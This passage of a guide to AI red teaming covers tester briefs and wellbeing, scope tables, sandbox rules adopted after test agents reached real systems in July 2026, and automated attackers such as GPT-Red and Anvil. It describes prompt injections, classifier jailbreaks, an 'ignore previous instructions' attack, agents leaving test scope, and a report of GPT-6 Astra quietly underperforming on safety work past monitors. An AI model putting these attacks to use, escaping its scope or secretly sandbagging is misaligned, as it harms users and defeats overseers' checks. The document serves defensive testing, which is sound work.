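| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects, but the effect of how detailed the instructions were depended on the type of harm. Instructions that named one specific harm had the highest success rate for psychological harm and the lowest for the other two areas. On the most heavily guarded of the five models, success at eliciting physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either kind of narrower instructions, probably because naming a serious harm triggered refusals.

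Feffer and colleagues estimated how much each influence typically changed an attack's odds of success. The choice of target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31, and the area of harm named in the instructions by about 1.24. In these tests, the area of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model.

The evidence for worked examples and definitions is weaker than 20,812 results might suggest, because the researchers did not add or remove these features themselves. Two of the five original sets contained examples, and the split for definitions was also two against three, so some other difference between the sets could explain the results. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model as the attacker, the effects were in the same direction. But the effects of examples and definitions became clearly significant only after the researchers stopped adjusting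 for differences between the original sets, which are the main rival explanation. When the frontier model was the target, the length of the instructions made no clear difference.

The study also used a single AI judge and counted successful attacks without measuring how varied they were. Most importantly, it involved no human testers. It is good evidence that instructions can change the results of automated red teaming, and a reason to expect that they can change human testers' results too, though the size and even the direction of each effect could differ.

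### Briefing a team that returns for every release

Accounts from human testers suggest that a brief can narrow what they look for. One expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had to check whether a model would reproduce any of four or five thousand sensitive terms. That check was unlikely to reveal a harmful answer written in ordinary words. A manager also told the expert to avoid attacks already documented online, because the manager assumed engineers had fixed them. A team that tests each release under that instruction would never learn whether an old weakness had returned.

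The team should give every brief a version number and store it with the results. Suppose Model B's developer included worked examples in its last brief but not in this one. If the difference in the simulations carried over, the success rate would fall by a third, from 21.7% to 14.4%, even though the model had not improved. The developer could avoid this by keeping one brief fixed across releases for comparisons and writing new ones for exploration.

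Examples give new testers a quick start, but in a team that stays together, people may keep producing variations of whatever worked last time. Changing the examples at each release, or giving some testers none, would reduce that risk. Removing definitions of harm because of this study would be a mistake. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may trigger refusals, which are a problem with AI systems more than with people, and graders need definitions anyway.

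The brief also affects how to read a null result. If all 300 failed attempts on Model B followed one brief with one example, they covered a narrower range of attacks than 300 attempts under several briefs would have. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without the instructions the red teamers received. If the brief's exact wording might help attackers, a developer can still publish its length, its subject and whether it included examples or definitions.

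### The strain on testers

Testers spend their days trying to produce material that most people would avoid. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this differs from content moderation, where workers review what others have posted, because a red-team tester has to imagine what an abuser would want and then get the model to produce it. Testers in earlier research and press accounts reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In one of those studies, people who were better at the work felt worse about themselves. But testers whom Anthropic surveyed felt positive about their tasks.

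Nobody knows how common serious harm is among testers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on them, so most of the evidence comes from content moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) found moderate to severe distress in over a quarter of a large sample of moderators at one international company. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) concluded that moderation may put some workers at higher risk but could not show that it causes illness. The paper predicts a similar risk in red teaming if people face repeated exposure, pressure from their employer and poor support.

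Most companies covered by Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support. One woman described how her employer gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who disliked the work left or moved to other tasks, and managers thought women were less likely to quit.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes protections for people who tested models for prejudice against groups they belonged to. Participants worked for a single session of at most 45 minutes and received full pay even if they stopped early, while a counselling psychologist watched for signs of distress. The researchers did not test which of these measures helped, and they doubt that a large company could run such a hands-on scheme without changes.

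Pendse and colleagues borrow other ideas from professions with similar strains. Actors use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character after a performance, and a tester could do something similar by keeping a separate computer profile for attacks. Teams could also discuss how an attack felt as well as how it worked, and managers could vary people's assignments. These proposals are based on analogy, not trials, though the conversations have some indirect support. In one study of moderators described in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress. So was having mental health services available, but using them was not. This doesn't show that the services fail, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help.

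Confidentiality agreements can make such conversations harder. A developer should tell testers in writing that they may discuss their own feelings with a therapist or other testers, as long as they leave out technical details. It should offer contractors the same care as staff, because many contract moderators lacked the health insurance to pay for their own. *AURA* (2024) recommends that support also cover recruitment, tools and retention, and that leaders promote it.

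Using AI systems as attackers only partly reduces this burden, because somebody still has to read the output. Feffer and colleagues found stories of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking theirs. Graders therefore need the same breaks as attackers, and the same right to refuse a topic. For each of the most disturbing subjects, Model B's developer should prepare at least two people, so that one can stop without leaving the combination untested. If both stop early, the record should show fewer attempts, and nobody should press them to reach a target.

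## Setting the scope and the rules of the exercise

Even skilled testers need to know what to attack, under which conditions, and what to leave alone. The lead should put this in writing before the attack period starts. Anyone who reads the results needs the same document, because "no successful attack" means little without a list of what the testers could try.

### From threat model to test plan

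A threat model describes a possible attacker. The team has to make six decisions to turn that description into specific tasks for a tester. The table shows these decisions for one of Model B's combinations, data theft through an agent with tools. In this example, the agent is an assistant that reads and sends a customer's email.

| Decision | Model B's answer | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A stranger with no special knowledge of AI | Testers don't use what they know about the model's training |
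| Access | Can email the customer but can't log in to the account | Attacks arrive only in incoming messages |
| Goal | To obtain private messages | Engineers put marked private messages in a fake inbox |
| Surface | The email assistant, with permission to read, search and send | Testers attack a working copy of the whole product |
| Safeguards in place | Refusal training, and a request for approval before mail goes to a new address | Both stay on |
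| What counts as harm | Marked text reaches an address that the user has not approved | A program can check the outgoing mail |

Changing one answer produces a different test. For example, if the actor is a colleague who shares the account, the attack can come through ordinary requests to the assistant, and the approval step may not protect anyone because the colleague can click "approve".

Harm is easy to define for stolen emails but much harder in other cases. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports practitioners' accounts of models that refused a request and then answered it anyway, and of bomb-making instructions that looked alarming but were wrong or invented. One researcher who worked abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law at home was different. The team should agree on how to treat such cases before the first attack,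 because otherwise each grader will decide alone.

The team also needs to study the product before it lists the threats. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends this order. A team that doesn't know the email assistant can open attachments won't list attachments as a way to attack it.

### Microsoft's scheme and OWASP's manual

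Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team describes its attacks under five headings. "System" is the whole model or application under test. "Actor" is the person the testers imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions. "Tactics, techniques and procedures" covers the broad stages of the attack, the methods used, and the steps needed to repeat it. "Weakness" is the flaw that made the attack possible, and "impact" is the resulting harm. Where it can, the team matches tactics and techniques to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods. In the email example, the weakness might be that the assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's message, and the impact would be the loss of private mail.

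OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described these phases in July, when OWASP invited comments on a draft. The team first sets objectives, chooses people and agrees on rules. Testers then study the target's behaviour and defences, and map every point where someone could reach or influence it. After the attacks, they check whether a compromise can outlast a single chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and measure how far the damage would spread. In the last two phases, the team scores the results reproducibly and turns successful attacks into regression tests and monitoring rules.

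Microsoft's scheme therefore describes an attack, while OWASP's manual describes a project from start to finish. Each can lead a team to check something it might miss with the other. Microsoft's "actor" heading can include a customer who causes a failure by accident. OWASP's phases follow an intruder through a system, so a team could complete them all without considering that customer. A team using Microsoft's headings could record lasting damage to an agent's memory under "impact", but none of the headings would lead testers to look for it.

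Model B's developer could use NeuralTrust's phases to plan its calendar and Microsoft's five headings to write up each finding. NeuralTrust offers no evidence that teams following the phases find more failures, and it has an interest in the manual, whose appendix features one of its own attack techniques. The developer would also need a separate list of what nobody attacked. It could build that list from the results of the mapping phase, but not from Microsoft's headings, which a team fills in only for attacks it carries out.

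### Model B's scope table

Model B's staff pair each of five areas of harm with each of four surfaces to get their 20 combinations. In the table, "final" means the team tested the combination on the final version, and "checkpoint" means it tested only an earlier one.

| Area of harm | Chat product | Developer interface | Agent with tools | Voice mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Not tested |
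| Data theft | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Final | Not tested |
| Help with cyberattacks | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Final | Not tested |
| Help with biological weapons | Checkpoint | Final | Not tested | Not tested |
| Encouraging self-harm | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Not tested | Checkpoint |

The 300 attempts without a success belong to data theft through the agent. For each of the six omissions, the team records a reason.

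| Untested combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| Fraud, voice mode | The test copy of voice mode arrived late, leaving time for only one area of harm |
| Data theft, voice mode | Voice mode can't open files or accounts, so there is little to steal |
| Cyberattacks, voice mode | Staff thought that spoken code would be too awkward to use |
| Biological weapons, voice mode | Staff assumed that the chat result would also apply to voice |
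| Biological weapons, agent | The invited biologist had no hours left |
| Self-harm, agent | Both testers prepared for the subject stopped before reaching this surface |

Some of these reasons are better than others. Anyone can check that voice mode has no access to files, and that reason holds until voice mode gains access. The assumption about biological weapons and voice is weaker, since the filter that protects the chat product might not examine speech. An engineer could probably find out in an hour. The biologist's lack of time explains the other biological omission but doesn't reduce the risk.

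The record should also name who accepted each omission and what change would reopen the decision. Otherwise the team may leave the same six boxes empty at the next release simply because they were empty at this one.

### Why 14 of 20 is not 70% of the risk

The combinations don't carry equal risk. Suppose staff divide 100 points of risk among the 20, giving 30 to biological weapons through the agent, which wasn't tested, and splitting the rest equally among the other 19. The 14 tested combinations then account for about 52 points. If all six omissions were minor and carried one point each, the tested ones would account for 94. Staff would be guessing at these weights, but weighting every combination equally is a less plausible guess.

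The percentage also depends on how staff draw the table. If they had treated voice mode as part of the chat product, the same testing would have covered 13 of 15 combinations, or 87%. If they had divided the agent into an email assistant, a web browser and a coding tool, and testers had attacked only one of these each time, it would have covered 14 of 30, or 47%. A developer that wants to compare coverage between releases therefore has to keep the table fixed or recalculate the old figure whenever the table changes.

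The figure of 14 also counts a combination as tested whether it got hundreds of attempts or a dozen.

### Conditions that change what a result means

Two teams testing the same combination can learn different things if one attacks the bare model and the other attacks the full product, with its filters, permissions and connected software. Any of these additions may stop an attack or provide a new way in. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends assessing the model, the way a product implements it, the infrastructure and the behaviour of the running system. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has testers try individual prompts first and then attack the entire system. This order helps to locate a failure, because if a prompt works on the model but not on the product, something in the product is stopping it.

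Testers sometimes turn safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute does this with developers' cybersecurity filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). If an attack succeeds with the filters off, the team still doesn't know whether a customer could repeat it. If the attack fails even then, it will probably fail against the product too, unless the product gives the model tools it lacked in the test.

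Results in one language may not hold in another. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described asking a model whether long phone use would affect the user's eyesight. The model replied in English with a harsh warning that it would ruin the user's vision, but in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another practitioner warned that an answer can be fine in English and awkward in Korean, even when the translation is correct. The record should therefore name the languages testers used.

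Conversation length matters too. Of the 22 practitioners in the study, 19 worked only on single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and judges the reply. A harmful aim is easier to hide when a user spreads it over several messages. The paper cites research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. That figure may not apply to Model B, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean result from single messages as evidence about long conversations.

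For agents, the team should record which tools were connected and what permissions they had. An attack may fail only because a simulated inbox lacks a feature of the real one. A successful attack also does more damage when the agent can send mail than when it can only read it.

Of the test conditions, a raw count describes the attackers' effort worst. Suppose the 300 attempts on Model B were 20 versions each of 15 ideas, all in English and most of them a single email. They would be fairly good evidence that those 15 ideas don't work, but much weaker evidence about a sixteenth. Several practitioners in the study raised this problem with existing test sets. One found that a set of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. The team should therefore record the number of distinct ideas, the testers' hours and their relevant skills alongside the number of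 attempts.

### Harms that are easy to measure

The choice of harms may be biased. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* argues that current red teaming covers only "narrow slices of AI risk" that are easy to measure, matter for regulation or have caused public controversy. If so, a developer could complete its scope table and still miss important harms.

This claim comes from the paper's review of earlier research. The interviews don't test it directly, but they do suggest how such a bias could arise. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing sets of harmful prompts, sometimes to compare their results with earlier work, and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with those sets. One chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because these seemed the most important and "most straightforward". None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. The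 practitioners also tended to assess the risk to people in general, without asking whether it was greater for children or older adults.

This is limited evidence about how companies test their releases. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, although the researchers invited 16 people from industry. The researchers found candidates mainly through public datasets and code, so they were likely to recruit people whose job is to turn harms into prompts that a computer can score. They also excluded work on images, sound, computer code and security exploits, which takes up much of a release team's time. A company may have subject experts that a student lacks, but its deadline also gives staff a separate reason to prefer harms they can score quickly.

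Model B's table fits the claim quite well, since a grader can usually recognise all five of its harms in a single transcript. The table has no row for a teenager who gradually comes to depend on the chat product as a companion, although the paper notes that children and teenagers increasingly use chatbots this way and that some of the worst effects come from continued interaction. The team can't observe months of use in a 16-day attack period, but it can add the harm to the list of exclusions and ask the staff who study the released product to look for it.

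One way to check for this bias would be to compare the scope table with complaints and incidents from earlier releases. If a harm appears often in the complaints but never in the table, the team should have to explain why. The researchers recommend starting from a particular community and how its members use the product, instead of searching for as many failures as possible.

### Written rules for the testers

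The rules should begin with authorisation, naming the person who approved the exercise, the accounts and model versions testers may use, the systems they may attack and the dates. Colleagues' mailboxes, customers' accounts and other companies' services are off limits unless their owners agree in writing. Security staff need a list of the testers' accounts to avoid blocking them. OpenAI cut off the university lab of one participant in the interview study after the lab's red teaming triggered a terms-of-use warning.

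Before testing starts, the team also needs to set rules for where testers store dangerous outputs, who can open them and when someone deletes them. A biologist can judge a set of instructions by reading it, and nobody should try it out. Engineers often need only a description of the failure and a way to reproduce it under supervision, so the full text doesn't have to go into the ordinary bug tracker. If an answer looks like real help with a weapon, the tester should stop rather than try to improve it, and tell a designated person. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to create in many countries even as a test, so the company's lawyers have to approve another way to test for it in advance.

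Stopping conditions should be specific enough for a tired tester to apply. For the email assistant, a test might stop if the agent contacts a real address, if a real customer's data appears in the inbox, or if the agent does something nobody can explain. The lead and the on-call security engineer have the authority to stop a test, but they also need a quick way to do it. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from a government security agency, advises organisations to try out their emergency shutdown before they need it. It also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. Model B's team could rehearse a shutdown during the five days it spends setting up access.

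Isolating a test keeps mistakes made during it from affecting real people or systems. Mail that the assistant sends from the fake inbox should go to a folder that only the testers can see, even if it is addressed to a real person. The stolen messages should be invented, and any passwords in them should not work anywhere.

### Tighter control of agents since July 2026

In July 2026, organisations discovered that AI agents in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards had reached real systems outside the tests. Developers and outside testers then changed how they run these tests.

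Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, tests that don't need the internet run in a sandbox, an isolated system whose only outside connection is to the model. Someone checks the isolation before every evaluation. The model being tested also probes the sandbox for weaknesses and tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

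Testers must also confirm that the task has a solution. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which can take them out of scope. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured task that has no solution within the permitted scope.

Every prompt must now state which targets and actions are in scope. In four earlier cases that Anthropic (2026) investigated, none of the prompts did this, and they falsely stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. A monitor that is given the scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

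UK AISI made similar changes. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, monitor runs as they happen, and check that the intended route to a solution works. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. OpenAI (2026) said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and learns of incidents.

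These controls take money and time. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Relying on clear instructions to the model could save money, but the Australian guidance warns against depending only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Having both instructions and network controls is useful because each can still provide protection when the other fails.

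Full isolation also makes some tests less realistic. Irregular, a testing company whose evaluations were among those that reached outside systems, told CyberScoop that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. The point is reasonable, since a real attacker can download tools and look things up, though the company has an interest in defending its methods. UK AISI allows narrow, controlled access where a test needs it.

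Anthropic doesn't require its full set of practices for models with their normal safeguards, so Model B's team could use simpler arrangements for most of its table. It would need the strictest ones if it turned the filters off to test whether the agent would help with cyberattacks. If one of those tests needed a live website, the team could get the owner's permission, open a connection to that address alone and have someone watch the run. The team would then record that the agent could not reach the rest of the internet, although a real attacker could.

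## Using AI systems as attackers

An automated attacker can run overnight against many copies of a product at once, while a human tester has to write each attack and read the reply. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported automated systems that outperformed people in particular tests.

### How the loop works

An automated attacker needs a goal, a way to reach the target and a way to tell how well each attempt went. For Model B's email assistant, the goal might be to make the assistant send a marked private message to an address the customer hasn't approved. The attacker writes an email, and test software puts it in the fake inbox. After the assistant has run, the attacker receives a score and a record of what the assistant did. If the assistant ignored the email, the attacker might try something quite different. If the assistant opened the private message but didn't send it, the attacker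 would probably keep the idea and change the details. The attacker continues until an attack works or the budget runs out.

Scoring is easy in this example because a program can check the outgoing mail. A simple program can't tell whether an answer about a virus would help someone make a weapon, so developers often use a second AI model as the judge. If the judge wrongly scores some failed attacks as successes, the attacker will produce more of them.

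*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker of that name, compared two ways of using a general model as an attacker, with the same number of tries in each. The model either made separate attempts without seeing earlier results, or made them in sequence and revised after each one. With this feedback, it succeeded on a larger share of tasks, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

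By Kaur's reasoning, though, a series of attempts that build on one another counts as a single trial, so the team should record how many separate sessions the attacker ran as well as how many messages it sent.

### Replay, instruction and training

People use "automated red teaming" for methods that differ a great deal.

| Method | What happens during the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Software sends stored prompts and scores the replies | Nothing adapts to the new model |
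| Instructed attacker | A general AI model follows instructions to write attacks and revise them | Results depend heavily on the model and the instructions |
| Trained attacker | A model that earned rewards for successful attacks in training writes and revises new ones | Expensive to build, and may favour the kinds of attack that earned rewards |

In replay, a team reruns the stored attacks in its regression set without revising them in response to the results. This costs little and gives the same test every time, but if a stored attack fails on a new model, a slightly different version might still work. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks that had succeeded against one model on the other eight. They didn't always work, because many exploited weaknesses specific to one model.

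OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show that replaying old attacks can make a model look safer than testing it with new ones. When OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, the success rate was zero after a person corrected one grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, some succeeded, at a rate below 4%.

An instructed attacker is quick to set up, and the team can switch to a better model whenever one appears. The wording of the attacker's instructions matters, as Feffer and colleagues found when they compared briefs with and without worked examples. A trained attacker takes much longer to prepare. OpenAI was already using one in December 2025 to find weaknesses in ChatGPT Atlas's browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort, trained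 with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections, which are attempts to get a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An indirect injection is placed in something an agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. A direct injection is a message in the conversation meant to override higher-priority rules, such as those set by the company that runs the product.

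OpenAI used self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. One round works as follows:

1. Training software picks a task, such as searching the web, and a model to carry it out. This model is the defender.
2. The software gives GPT-Red a goal and one place to write, such as a single search result.
3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, sees what happens, revises them and submits a final version.
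4. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender does its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, and another round begins.

The defender has to finish its task because a model that does nothing is easy to protect but useless to customers. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Against a varied group, it had to find each model's particular weaknesses. Its attacks also became more complex over time. It began with crude orders to ignore previous instructions and later wrote text that imitated the defender's own reasoning.

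OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on an internal copy of the 2025 competition, with an older model, GPT-5.1, as the target. The scenarios differed from those in training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the system succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Specialised training explains only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, a general model, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single untested attack, and much better once it could test its attacks on the target. GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks, the two systems made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. A developer that can't afford to train an attacker could therefore get much of the benefit by letting a general model test its attacks on the target repeatedly.

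The competition also fixed the scenarios in advance, so it couldn't reward anyone for thinking of a new one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

GPT-Red can also attack a real product. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This was one machine in OpenAI's own office, but it shows that attacks developed on a simulation can work on the real system, which matters to release teams that test with a fake inbox.

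### What the 0.05% figure measures

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and afterwards reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The tests took place in environments that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. But because the model had trained against the same attacker, the result measures its resistance to a familiar attacker in new environments.

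The figure therefore shows that the training worked well against the attacker that supplied the training attacks. Anyone who attacks in a similar way will probably fail too, but the figure is much weaker evidence about attackers who work differently. OpenAI's falling failure rates across earlier releases have the same limitation, because predecessors of GPT-Red had supplied training attacks since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (the company's two accounts differ on which).

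Harder tests of GPT-5.6 produced much higher failure rates. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues held back the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, along with several whole datasets and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. It resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but the remaining failure rate of about 4% is still some 80 times the headline figure. Grading errors account for some of these failures, and the researchers deliberately chose strong attacks, so the harder tests don't reflect everyday use either.

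The 84% and 0.05% figures also measure different things, so it would be a mistake to present them as a fall. GPT-Red found a successful indirect attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while 0.05% is the average success rate of individual direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The successes may instead cluster in a few weak spots, in which case most attackers would fail and a few would succeed quickly.

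Testing with an unfamiliar attacker would help show whether the resistance is general. Ideally, different people would build this attacker from a different family of models, and the target would not have trained on any of its attacks. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained on many of the same kinds of task as GPT-5.6, so the two may share blind spots. The replayed competition attacks came from outside this family, so their failure is encouraging, but they couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6.

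Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation built their own automated attack system, which refined a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. Once a developer trains on such attacks, the system that produced them is no longer unfamiliar, so the next release needs a new attacker.

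### Anthropic's Anvil

Anthropic described its automated attacker, Anvil, in November 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's technical post, explains how it works. Anvil runs many independent sessions of Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack the target in parallel. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages or asking in another language. Each session then revises its requests in response to what the target does. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general abilities. It also has tools, including one for probing the scores given by classifiers, the filters that judge whether a request or answer is dangerous.

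The main comparison with people tested eight biology questions from Anthropic's bug bounties against each of three generations of the classifiers that protect its products. In 23 of the 24 pairings, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than any bounty participant had, and in the other it matched the best human result. Three universal jailbreaks from Anvil were also more severe than the two best from the latest bounty, both on average and in the worst case.

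| Test | Effort and result for people | Effort and result for Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | In one bounty, more than seven weeks and 430 hours for a severe jailbreak on one of eight questions and weaker ones on three | 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information |
| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | About 102,200 requests and over 27 hours to the first substantial leak | 435 requests to the first substantial leak |
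| Cyberattack tasks in a simulation | Over 225 hours and 42,000 requests without a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 | Half an hour to three and a half hours to the first success on each of 24 pairings of task and model |

The 430 hours are people's working time, while Anvil's one or two days are elapsed time, during which many sessions ran at once. The table therefore shows how soon a developer gets an answer, which matters in a six-week release window, but not which method costs less. It is fairer to compare results for the same number of requests, and in biology Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average by that measure. Anvil may still have had better information than the bounty participants. If they could see only whether the classifier had blocked them, Anvil's access to scores would have helped it tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

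Anvil's advantage varied in size and kind by subject. For hidden reasoning, its worst leaks were about as severe as the experts', so it was mainly faster and broader. The experts had their first substantial leak at 102,200 requests, and by the same number of requests Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The cyber comparison is harder to interpret, because a universal jailbreak is a higher standard than success on one task, and Anthropic rejected most of the outside experts' reported successes.

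Anvil's success also exposed weaknesses in the safeguards. Within two days, it found serious ways past classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products. Most outsiders would lack Anvil's tools and its freedom to send suspicious requests, and the safeguards did slow it down. In the cyber tests, some tasks took up to about 28 times as many messages with the target's safeguards on. This helps make attacks require more resources, as Microsoft's red team recommends, but a determined attacker can also automate the work.

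### The goal that Anthropic set itself

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, and had "moderate confidence" of doing so by 1 January 2027. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and would count as met if Anthropic's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

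The evidence was a comparison with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, in which AI won 23 times and tied once. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that the company presented no independent validation and that the result doesn't mean AI is better than safety experts in general.

Setting a measurable goal in advance makes the claim more credible than one based on a comparison chosen after the results were in. But Anthropic designed the test, ran it and decided it had passed. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal also included chemical ones. The 24 pairings are weaker evidence than 24 separate contests would be, because the same eight questions appear three times and a method that beats one classifier may also beat the next. Anthropic also hoped the method would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored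 attackers. Beating bounty participants doesn't show that it will, because a government team could have far more time and money, as well as its own automated attackers.

### When the attacker doesn't really attack

An automated attacker can find no failures because it is weak, is blocked or refuses the task, and the summary figure may look the same in each case.

Anvil's attacks succeeded more often when it used a stronger Claude model. Its tools mattered too, since it completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous best system on a similar budget. A null result from any such system therefore becomes less informative as better models appear. People who attack Model B a year after its release may use a model that didn't exist when the team ran its tests.

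The attacker's own safeguards can also stop it, because a request to write a jailbreak looks like misuse. When Anthropic left these safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. If each of Model B's 300 attempts came from a separate session and 97% were blocked, only nine would have reached the target. Even an attack that works one time in four would fail all nine times with a probability of about 7.5%, so reporting "no success in 300 attempts" would be misleading. The team should count blocked sessions separately and leave them out of the number of attempts.

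Developers can avoid the problem by using an internal model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did in several of its GPT-Red experiments, but outsiders often can't. For example, when Skye and Eam (2026) had an OpenAI model try to improve another model's safety in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, they left out biological and medical questions because these might have triggered safeguards. An attacker without safeguards also needs the kind of containment that Anthropic tightened after the July 2026 incidents.

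Counting blocks misses some of the attacker's failures. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Model B's team could guard against this by first running its attacker on an older model with known weaknesses. If the attacker doesn't find them, its failure on the new model is little evidence that the new model is safe. If it does, a person should still read some of the unsuccessful sessions, since the attacker might try harder in one test than in another.

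Automated attackers also produce apparent successes that aren't real failures by the defender. In one of OpenAI's tests, the defender had an instruction never to use emoji or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models often exploited such edge cases. The researchers also had to reject jailbreaks in which the attacker supplied the harmful content itself and asked only for something like a translation.

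Finally, an AI attacker is best at the kinds of attack it was trained on. GPT-Red has been trained less on images, long conversations and getting past refusals on harmful subjects, so a similar system would suit Model B's data-theft row better than its self-harm row.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

People should decide what to attack and what counts as harm, because an automated attacker works towards the goal it receives. If the scope table omits a risk, such as teenagers coming to depend on a chatbot, the attacker won't flag the omission. People also still contribute new ideas. Participants in Anthropic's bounty used some strategies that Anvil never found, although Anvil's results were better overall.

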